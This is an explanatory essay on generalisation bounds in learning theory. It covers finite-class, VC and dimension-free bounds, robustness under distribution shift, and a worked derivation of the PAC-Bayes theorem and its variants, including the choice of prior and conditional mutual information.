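# PAC-Bayes Bounds, Robustness Guarantees and the Search for Dimension-Free Alternatives

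## What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a predictor learned from examples will err on new ones. The limit depends on quantities the trainer can compute, chiefly the predictor's error on the training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, apply to predictors drawn at random from a distribution learned from the data. They become looser as that distribution moves further from one fixed before the data arrived. For models with far more parameters than training examples, they are often too loose to be useful, so theorists have looked for bounds that do not include the number of parameters. They have also looked for bounds that still hold when the new data differ from the training data. Both efforts build on older ideas from statistical learning theory, which can be introduced using classification into two classes.

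### Risk, sample and confidence

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) imagines a wildlife project that counts sea bass with an underwater camera. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the average brightness, and people label a sample of pictures as bass or not. A learning algorithm takes the labelled sample and returns a predictor, a rule that labels any further picture from its two numbers. The *loss* on a picture is 0 if the predictor labels it correctly and 1 otherwise.

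Suppose pictures and their true labels come from an unknown probability distribution $D$. The *risk* $R(h)$ of a predictor $h$ is its expected loss under $D$, which here is the probability that it mislabels a new picture. The *empirical risk* $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on the $n$ training pictures. We can't compute the risk without knowing $D$, but a generalisation bound lets us use the empirical risk, which we can compute from the sample, to bound the risk.

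The bound relies on the assumption that the training pictures and the new pictures are independent draws from the same distribution $D$. Sterkenburg reports that statisticians disagree about how often this is realistic. If a flood clouds the river after training, the new pictures will be darker and will no longer come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

Even when the assumption holds, a sample can be unrepresentative. Every bound therefore carries a failure probability $\delta$ and has roughly this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, $R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \varepsilon$. Here $1-\delta$ is the *confidence*, $\varepsilon$ is the error term, and the *sample complexity* is the number of examples required for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The probability applies to the drawing of samples, before anyone has looked at one. Sterkenburg warns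 that it takes a further argument to conclude that this particular predictor, with its low training error, probably has a low risk.

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant used these parts to define learning. A class of predictors is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learning method, given enough examples, returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a predictor whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The method must work for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution. According to Sterkenburg (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, the name seems to come from Angluin and Laird.

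### From one predictor to a thousand

Take a single predictor, fixed before the data arrive. Its losses on $n$ examples are independent zeros and ones with mean $R(h)$, like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray:

$$P\big(|\hat R(h) - R(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n = 10{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.0136$. If the predictor mislabels 4% of 10,000 fresh examples, then with 95% confidence its risk lies between about 2.6% and 5.4%. Practitioners rely on this calculation whenever they hold out a test set.

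The bound is no longer a guarantee if the same examples are also used to choose the predictor. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) makes this point about the one-sided version of the formula. If each of 1,000 candidates has up to a 5% chance of an empirical risk that is off by more than 1.36 percentage points, up to 50 of them will be off by that much on average. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the lowest empirical risk will tend to pick one whose true risk is higher.

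The repair is to ask that all the candidates be accurate at once. Let $H$ be a finite class of $|H|$ predictors, listed before the data arrive. The proof, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out in full, starts from Hoeffding's inequality for each $h$ separately: the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the chance that any predictor in $H$ has such a gap is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Put this equal to $\delta$ and solve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

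$$|R(h) - \hat R(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $7.60 + 3.00 = 10.60$, the denominator is 20,000, and the error term is 0.023. If the chosen predictor mislabels 4% of its training examples, its risk is at most 6.3%, however the algorithm chose it. Choosing among 1,000 predictors, rather than fixing one in advance, adds about one percentage point to the bound. A million predictors would raise the error term only to 0.030, since it depends on the logarithm of the class size. Reducing the error term to 0.01 with the original 1,000 predictors would take about 53,000 examples.

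A predictor with no training mistakes gets a much better bound, $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is about 0.1% with the same numbers. The bound is better because a predictor with risk $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, whose exponent contains $\varepsilon$ where Hoeffding's has $\varepsilon^2$.

### Infinite classes

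Most classes of predictors in use are infinite, which makes the finite-class bound infinite too. For example, the class of thresholds on a line has one predictor for each real number $t$, which labels a number 1 if it exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. On $n$ distinct numbers, these predictors produce only $n+1$ different strings of labels, because moving $t$ changes a label only when $t$ crosses one of the numbers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis based their 1971 theory on counting labellings instead of predictors.

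A class *shatters* a set of points if its predictors can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, since no threshold labels the smaller number 1 and the larger 0. Half-planes, which label the points on one side of a straight line 1 and the rest 0, have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two. They shatter no set of four points. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three, and if the four are corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. With $d$ input coordinates, the corresponding predictors are half-spaces, which have VC dimension $d+1$.

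Once $n$ exceeds the VC dimension $k$, a class can produce at most $(en/k)^k$ labellings of $n$ points, out of $2^n$ conceivable ones. That is enough to bring back the union bound. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples from the same distribution. If a predictor's risk is far from its empirical risk, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ as well, and on those $2n$ points any two predictors that assign the same labels count as one. One version of the result, with the constants that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* uses, is

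$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big[k\ln\frac{2en}{k} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\Big]}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error term is 0.16 for half-planes and 1.79 for half-spaces in 1,000 coordinates. No error rate exceeds 1, so the second bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it adds nothing to what we knew without looking at the data. With these constants, the bound becomes vacuous at around 230 coordinates.

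A class has the property of *uniform convergence* if, for any distribution and given enough examples, the empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the risk for every predictor in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Better proofs reduce the constants above, but they cannot remove the VC dimension. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) restates the theorem that the number of examples required for uniform convergence is bounded above and below by constant multiples of $(k + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The dependence on dimension remains even for predictors that fit the sample perfectly. In *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) construct distributions in $d \ge 2$ coordinates on which, with a probability that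 does not shrink as $n$ grows, some half-space makes no training mistakes but has a risk of order $(d/n)\ln(n/d)$.

### What "dimension" counts

In work on generalisation, "dimension" and the letter $d$ can mean the number of parameters, the VC dimension or the number of input coordinates. The difference is easy to miss with half-spaces, because on $d$ coordinates they have $d+1$ parameters and VC dimension $d+1$.

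Input dimension, parameter count and VC dimension all differ for a rule that looks at one of 1,000 measurements and answers 1 if that measurement exceeds a threshold. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates, the rule has two parameters (the choice of measurement and the threshold), and its VC dimension is 12. Shattering a set of points means picking out every subset of them. A single measurement only ranks the points, so it can pick out just one subset of each size (the top one, the top two, and so on). Thirteen points have 1,716 subsets of size six, too many for 1,000 measurements. Twelve points have 924, and with suitable rankings 924 measurements cover those and the subsets of every other size. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a general inequality for rules that use few of many features, which gives a cruder upper bound of 73 here, still far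 below 1,000.

A class of predictors can also have few parameters and a large VC dimension. Predictors that label a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have a single parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably placed points, each possible labelling is matched by some value of $a$. For neural networks built from threshold units, the number of parameters $p$ does limit the VC dimension, which is at most of order $p \log p$. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that a VC bound for such a network becomes informative only when there are about as many examples as parameters. Yet many deep networks have far more parameters than examples, can fit even randomly assigned labels, and still do well on new data.

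A bound is *dimension-free* if none of the three counts appears in it. Some other quantity takes their place, such as the length of a weight vector or the number of training examples needed to rebuild the predictor. That quantity may still grow with the dimension. For example, a weight vector with $d$ entries of size 1 has length $\sqrt d$, so a bound of order (length)²/$n$ becomes a bound of order $d/n$.

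A bound also cannot be both dimension-free and small for every distribution. Kontorovich and Larsen recall classical lower bounds showing that, for any learning algorithm, the gap from the best risk in the class is still at least of order $k/n$ in the worst case. A dimension-free bound must therefore be large on some data, but it can still be small for the data and trained predictor at hand. For example, some bounds depend on the *margin*, the distance by which a linear predictor gets an example right after scaling. These bounds give useful guarantees for half-spaces that fit the training points with a large margin, but little or no guarantee for those that fit the same points with a very small margin.

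### Two kinds of robustness

So far the new examples have come from the same distribution as the training data, called the *source*. The distribution on which people use the predictor is called the *target*. A predictor is robust to a changed distribution if its risk stays low on a target that differs from the source, for instance when the bass camera moves to another river.

Robustness to perturbed inputs is about single examples. Something alters an input $x$ slightly, to $x'$, and the predictor should still give the right label. If the alteration may be the worst possible one within a distance $r$, the quantity to control is

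$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \mathrm{loss}(h(x'),y)\Big],$$

the average over examples of the worst loss nearby.

Random perturbations are milder than worst-case ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers inputs whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$, with noise that flips each coordinate independently with probability $\eta$. A predictor that outputs the first coordinate changes its answer with probability $\eta$. A predictor that outputs the product of $k$ coordinates changes its answer with probability $\tfrac12(1-(1-2\eta)^k)$, which is 43% for $\eta = 0.01$ and $k = 100$. An attacker who can choose one coordinate to flip can always change either predictor's answer. Random noise of a fixed kind is a case of changed distribution, since the noisy inputs have their own distribution. Worst-case perturbation is different because the attacker chooses $x'$ based on the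 predictor, so another predictor would receive different inputs.

### Grue and the red pixel

A change in distribution causes a problem unrelated to constants or dimensions, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1946. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses still differ on every emerald that nobody examines before the date.

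Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version, in which someone trains a neural network to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Here $x$ is the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and $y$ is the pixel's colour (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The intended hypothesis is $x$. The hypothesis $x \oplus y$, which equals $x$ when $y = 0$ and reverses it when $y = 1$, gives the same label on every training photograph but mislabels every photograph with a yellow pixel.

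Suppose $x$ and $x \oplus y$ both belong to a class of 1,000 hypotheses and label all 10,000 training photographs correctly. The finite-class bound for zero training error then applies to both, and at 95% confidence each has a source risk of at most 0.1%. Their actual source risk is zero, because the source never produces a yellow pixel. On a target where every photograph has a yellow pixel, $x$ has a risk of zero and $x \oplus y$ has a risk of 100%. Neither a million more source photographs nor a held-out source test set would distinguish them. No bound on source risk can do so either, however tight it is and whatever it uses in place of dimension, because both hypotheses have the same source risk.

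Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary, so calling $x$ simpler does not settle the question. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues make a parallel point about classifiers, that under some parameterisations $x \oplus y$ is natural to express and $x$ is complicated. They conclude that any account of success on a changed distribution needs a principle that 1980s learning theory did not contain, and they propose one as a theorem about rules that depend on few input features.

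## The PAC-Bayes theorem and its proof

The union bound puts the same term, $\ln|H|$, in the risk bound of every predictor in a finite class $H$. For an infinite class, this term is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the list of predictors with a probability distribution $P$ over them, the *prior*, which the trainer fixes before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the trainer picks another distribution $Q$, the *posterior*, by any method. To label a new input, the trainer draws a predictor $h$ from $Q$ and uses its answer. The risk of this randomised predictor is the average $R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]$, and its empirical risk $\hat R(Q)$ is the same average of $\hat R(h)$.

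The price of learning is now the *KL divergence* of the posterior from the prior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big],$$

with densities in place of probabilities if the predictors form a continuum. It is zero when $Q = P$, positive otherwise, and infinite if $Q$ gives weight to something that $P$ rules out. Its unit is the nat. If the trainer keeps only the predictors in some region and leaves their relative weights alone, the divergence is $\ln(1/m)$, where $m$ is the prior probability of the region. A posterior 100 nats from the prior could therefore be the prior cut down to a region of probability $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

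### The theorem

For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published the first result of this kind in 1997, and David McAllester proved bounds close to this one in 1998 and 1999. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) quotes McAllester's 1999 version, which has $\tfrac52\ln n + 8$ where the formula above has $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. At $n = 10{,}000$, these terms are 31.0 and 5.3 nats, respectively.

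The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the trainer may try thousands on the same data and keep the one with the smallest bound without further correction.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is $\ln 4000 \approx 8.3$. If the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 100 nats, the error term is $\sqrt{108.3/20{,}000} \approx 0.07$. At 5,000 nats it is $\sqrt{5008.3/20{,}000} \approx 0.50$, so even with zero training error the bound guarantees nothing better than coin-flipping on a balanced two-class problem. Just short of 20,000 nats, or $2n$, the error term reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous.

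### The proof

The difficulty is that $Q$ depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. The proof moves the calculation from $Q$ to $P$, which does not depend on the sample. Let $\varphi$ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each predictor. Then for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

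This is the *change of measure* inequality, which Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in general form. To check it, reweight the prior by $e^{\varphi}$ to get a new distribution $G(h) = P(h)e^{\varphi(h)}/\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}]$. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|G) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] + \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}],$$

and since the left side is never negative, the inequality follows.

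Now choose $\varphi(h) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h), R(h))$. The lower-case kl compares two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

We need the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over samples for a single fixed $h$ with risk $r$. For the 0–1 loss, $h$ makes exactly $k$ mistakes with probability $\binom nk r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$, and in that case $e^{\varphi(h)}$ equals $(k/n)^k(1-k/n)^{n-k}$ divided by $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. When we multiply the two, the unknown risk $r$ cancels:

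$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big] = \sum_{k=0}^n \binom nk \Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}.$$

*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) uses Stirling's formula to show that this sum is at most $2\sqrt n$ for $n \ge 8$. It also uses a convexity argument to extend the result to any loss between 0 and 1. For $n = 10{,}000$, the sum is about 126 and $2\sqrt n$ is 200.

This bound holds for each fixed $h$, so it also holds on average over $P$. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, we can take the averages over $h$ and over samples in either order. Let $X = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}[e^{\varphi(h)}]$ be the average over the prior for a given sample. Then the mean of $X$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$.

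This exchange is the step that requires a prior chosen without the data. Suppose a trainer put all the prior weight on a predictor that had memorised the training labels, and then set $Q = P$. The divergence and the training error would both be zero, and the formula would give a risk bound of 2% even if the labels were random.

Markov's inequality finishes the argument. A non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ we have $X \le 2\sqrt n/\delta$. Putting this into the change of measure inequality gives, for every $Q$,

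$$n\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h), R(h))\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

The function kl is convex, so replacing the average of kl by the kl of the averages can only reduce the left side (Jensen's inequality). The result is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q), R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, turns this into the square-root bound. The proof only needs the event $X \le 2\sqrt n/\delta$ to hold with high probability, and $X$ does not depend on $Q$, so one use of Markov's inequality covers infinitely many posteriors.

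### Back to the finite class

Let $P$ give each of $|H|$ predictors the probability $1/|H|$, and let $Q$ put all its weight on the predictor $h$ that the algorithm returned. The divergence is then $\ln|H|$, and the theorem becomes

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the finite-class bound with $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ in place of $\ln 2$. With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, its error term is 0.028, compared with 0.023 from the union bound.

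The prior does not have to be uniform. For any prior $P$, the complexity term for returning $h$ is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is only 0.7 nats for a predictor that holds half the prior weight. But the weights must sum to one, and Alquier points out that the trainer therefore has to spread them more thinly over a larger class.

### When each form is tighter

The inequality that the proof reached just before applying Pinsker's inequality is itself a bound. Matthias Seeger and John Langford proved the first version and Maurer improved the logarithm, so it is often named after Seeger or Maurer. To use it, we solve numerically for the largest $R(Q)$ that satisfies it. It is never looser than the square-root form, because applying Pinsker's inequality can only loosen the bound. With no training error it reduces to $R(Q) \le 1 - e^{-b}$, where $b$ is the right-hand side, so the bound shrinks in proportion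 to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

Olivier Catoni's linear form comes from the same proof with a different choice of function, $\varphi(h) = \lambda(R(h) - \hat R(h))$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{\varphi(h)}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$, and the remaining steps lead to

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

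This bound has no $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, but the trainer must fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data. The best value is $\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta))}$, which depends on a divergence that is unknown in advance. A finite class with a uniform prior is an exception, because the divergence of any single predictor from the prior is always $\ln|H|$. For the 1,000 predictors, setting $\lambda = 890$ gives an error term of 0.022, exactly the same as the one-sided union bound.

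The table gives each form's upper bound on the risk for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with $\lambda$ set to 2,870, the best value for a divergence of 100 nats.

| KL (nats) | Training error | Square-root form | Small-kl form | Linear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 7.4% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 4% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 57.2% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 50.0% | 39.4% | over 100% |
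| 5,000 | 4% | 54.0% | 48.7% | over 100% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 100% | 89.8% | over 100% |

So the small-kl form is by far the best when the training error is low. The linear form is slightly better when the error is near one half and the trainer has guessed the divergence well, but it is useless when the guess is far off. The trainer can guard against a bad guess by trying several values of $\lambda$, which adds a term equal to the logarithm of the number of values, or 2.3 nats for ten values.

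Catoni also has a sharper bound, with a parameter $\beta > 0$ fixed in advance:

$$R(Q) \le \frac{1 - \exp\big(-\beta\hat R(Q) - \tfrac1n[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)]\big)}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) asked how much tighter a bound this style of proof could give if we compared the two risks with some convex function other than kl. They proved that, for any one dataset, no such function gives a tighter bound than Catoni's sharper bound with the best $\beta$, which equals the small-kl bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. But the guarantee no longer holds if we use the data to choose $\beta$. When they drew the training error and the divergence at random, they found a case in which every fixed $\beta$ did worse on average than the small-kl bound. Whether the extra logarithm can be removed altogether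 had been an open question since 2002. Maurer had shown that the average he bounds by $2\sqrt n$ is at least $\sqrt n$ for 0–1 losses, so removing the term would take a different kind of proof.

For training, people often prefer a looser version that is easier to minimise. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives one from the small-kl bound:

$$R(Q) \le \frac{\hat R(Q)}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 2.$$

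The small-kl bound implies the bound with $\lambda$ for every such $\lambda$ at once, so the trainer may alternate between adjusting $\lambda$ and $Q$ on the same data. In the table's second row, the bound with $\lambda$ gives 8.2% at the best $\lambda$, while the small-kl bound gives 7.6%.

### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed $\lambda$, we can find the posterior that minimises Catoni's linear bound exactly. Only two terms involve $Q$, so the task is to minimise $\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$. Take the identity from the change of measure step and set $\varphi = -\lambda\hat R$. It becomes

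$$\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|G)}{\lambda} - \frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{-\lambda\hat R(h)}\big].$$

The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when $Q = G$. The minimiser is therefore

$$G(h) = \frac{P(h)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R(h)}}{\mathbb{E}_{h'\sim P}\big[e^{-\lambda\hat R(h')}\big]},$$

the *Gibbs posterior*. It keeps the prior's weights but discounts each predictor exponentially for its training mistakes. With equal prior weights and $\lambda = 100$, a predictor with 4% training error gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 5%. With $\lambda = 890$ it gets about 7,300 times the weight. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the Gibbs posterior returns to the prior, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training mistakes.

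If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the true label, and $\lambda = n$, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior (though that loss is unbounded, so the proof above does not cover it). In PAC-Bayes the trainer can also use other posteriors. Alquier warns that a poor $\lambda$ only loosens the bound for a predictor trained some other way, but for the Gibbs posterior it also changes the predictor, and a loose bound can lead the trainer to choose a poor $\lambda$.

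### From a distribution to one predictor

The theorem applies to a predictor that draws a fresh $h$ from $Q$ for each input. Most people want to deploy one fixed predictor, but with continuous weights, concentrating $Q$ on a single setting gives no useful bound. A continuous prior gives each exact setting probability zero, so the KL divergence between such a $Q$ and the prior is infinite. This is why people who want a PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network usually add random noise to its weights.

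One way round this is to draw $h$ from $Q$ once and keep it. Alquier proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

This version replaces the divergence with the logarithm of the posterior-to-prior density ratio at the drawn predictor. The divergence is the average of that logarithm over the posterior, so an unlucky draw can give a larger value and a looser bound. The guarantee also covers only one rule for turning samples into posteriors, fixed in advance, so the trainer can no longer compare several posteriors and choose the best without loosening the bound.

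Another way is to combine the predictors. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average risk, so the original bound still holds. The 0–1 loss isn't convex, and the usual substitute for averaging is a majority vote weighted by $Q$. The vote errs on an input only if predictors holding at least half the weight err there, so its risk is at most $2R(Q)$. In the table's second row, 7.6% becomes 15.1%. The factor of two is often pessimistic because predictors that make different mistakes tend to outvote each other's errors, but we can't tell from $R(Q)$ alone whether this happens.

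Even for the randomised predictor, computing the bound takes an extra step, because $\hat R(Q)$ is an average over infinitely many predictors. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) estimates it from $m$ draws and adds a second small-kl bound for the sampling error, with $\ln(1/\delta')/m$ on the right. This second bound has no divergence term because $Q is fixed before sampling starts. The overall failure probability is $\delta + \delta'$. If 1,000 draws average 4% training error and $\delta' = 0.01$, the value to use in the main bound is 6.2%. With 100,000 draws, it is 4.2%.

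### Choosing the prior

The bound holds for any prior chosen independently of the sample, but its size depends on the prior. The simplest choice for a neural network is a distribution centred on its random initial weights. Several candidate priors $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ can be combined into a mixture that gives $P_j$ the weight $p_j$. For each $j$, the KL term is then at most $\ln(1/p_j)$ nats larger than it would be with $P_j$ alone. The next section covers how the KL term for a Gaussian prior changes with the number of weights.

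Seeger proposed splitting the data. The trainer builds the prior on one part and computes the bound on the rest, and the posterior may depend on both. Suppose that, with 10,000 examples, a prior fixed in advance leaves a divergence of 5,000 nats, while one built on half the data leaves 100. The error term falls from 0.50 to $\sqrt{107.9/10{,}000} \approx 0.10$, even though the bound is now computed on only 5,000 examples. *On generalisation and learning* (Guedj, 2026) reports experiments that Guedj and colleagues published in 2019 on small networks with on–off units. Training the prior on half the data, instead of centring it on random initial weights, lowered the bound from 15.3% to 3.0% for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, and from 28.3% to 5.8% on a dataset of internet advertisements.

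If the trainer keeps the held-out prior as the posterior, the divergence is zero and the held-out half is a test set. When data are plentiful and we only want a certificate, there may be little reason to use the rest of the PAC-Bayes machinery. With 30 to 60 examples, holding some back hurts the predictor, so Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes with test-set bounds on artificial one-dimensional problems, tuning the priors and the bounds to the family of problems. PAC-Bayes did about as well as a common test-set bound, obtained from the small-kl form by dropping the divergence and the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, but worse than the exact binomial calculation.

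A prior may even depend on all the training data, if no single example affects it much. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved this for priors that are *$\eta$-differentially private*, which means that replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\eta$. The right-hand side of the small-kl bound then grows by $\eta^2/2 + \eta\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, and $\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, this has the same effect as adding about 65 nats to the KL divergence.

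The proof requires only that $P$ be independent of the sample, so $P$ may depend on the data distribution $D$. Catoni's *localised* prior multiplies each predictor's weight under a starting prior by $e^{-\beta R(h)}$, which favours predictors with low true risk $R(h)$. We cannot compute this prior because $R(h)$ is unknown, but Catoni bounded the posterior's divergence from it using quantities that we can compute from the sample.

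We can also ask which distribution-dependent prior is best on average. Write $Q_S$ for the posterior that an algorithm produces from the sample $S$, and $\bar Q$ for the average of $Q_S$ over samples. The expected divergence splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)] = \mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\bar Q)] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P),$$

so the best prior is $\bar Q$. The remaining cost is the *mutual information* between the sample and the predictor, or how much the output reveals about the data on average.

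### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information can be infinite. An algorithm with real-valued weights might, for instance, record its whole training set in the later digits of one weight, with almost no effect on its predictions. In 2020 Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a measure that stays finite. Draw $2n$ examples from $D$ and arrange them in $n$ pairs. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which example goes into the training set. Then show someone all the pairs and the trained predictor, and ask how much they learn about the coins. Writing $\tilde Z$ for the pairs, $U$ for the coin tosses and $W$ for the algorithm's output, the *conditional mutual information* is

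$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(W; U \mid \tilde Z).$$

An algorithm that ignores its data has a CMI of zero. The CMI is at most $n\ln 2$ nats, because each of the $n$ coin tosses carries only $\ln 2$ nats. An algorithm that outputs its training set reaches this maximum if all the examples are distinct, because the output then determines every coin toss.

In PAC-Bayes terms, CMI is the expected divergence from the best prior that may depend on the pairs but not on the coins. The same change of measure, with Hoeffding's lemma applied to the coins, shows that the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. An algorithm that picks one of 1,000 predictors has a CMI of at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, so its expected gap is at most 0.037 with 10,000 examples. For the algorithm that outputs its training set, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. Unlike the PAC-Bayes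 theorem, this version bounds an average over samples, so the gap on a particular sample could be larger. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two families together because many of their proofs share the same steps and researchers in each found some of the results independently.

### Can the theory do without a substantive prior?

The theorem holds for every prior, so it gives no reason to expect a low risk from any particular one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that any account of why learning works must commit to a particular prior. Their example is an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want its value at 0. The obvious guess, $f_1(x) = x$, gives 0, but $f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with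 arithmetic modulo 19, fits the observations equally well and gives 9. The functions that fit are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0.

Class size doesn't distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, because there are 361 linear functions modulo 19 and also 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$, which include $f_2$. With a uniform prior on either class, a posterior concentrated on one member has a divergence of $\ln 361 = 5.9$ nats from the prior. More generally, the divergence stays the same if we apply any invertible relabelling of predictors to both the prior and the posterior. One such relabelling replaces every $h$ with $h \oplus f$, where $f$ is a fixed yes-or-no rule, and this is how the red-pixel hypothesis $x \oplus y$ arises from $x$. The training error does change, since a class built around $f_2$ will fit most larger samples from $f_1$ badly, but we can't use a bound on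 the gap to predict which class will fit.

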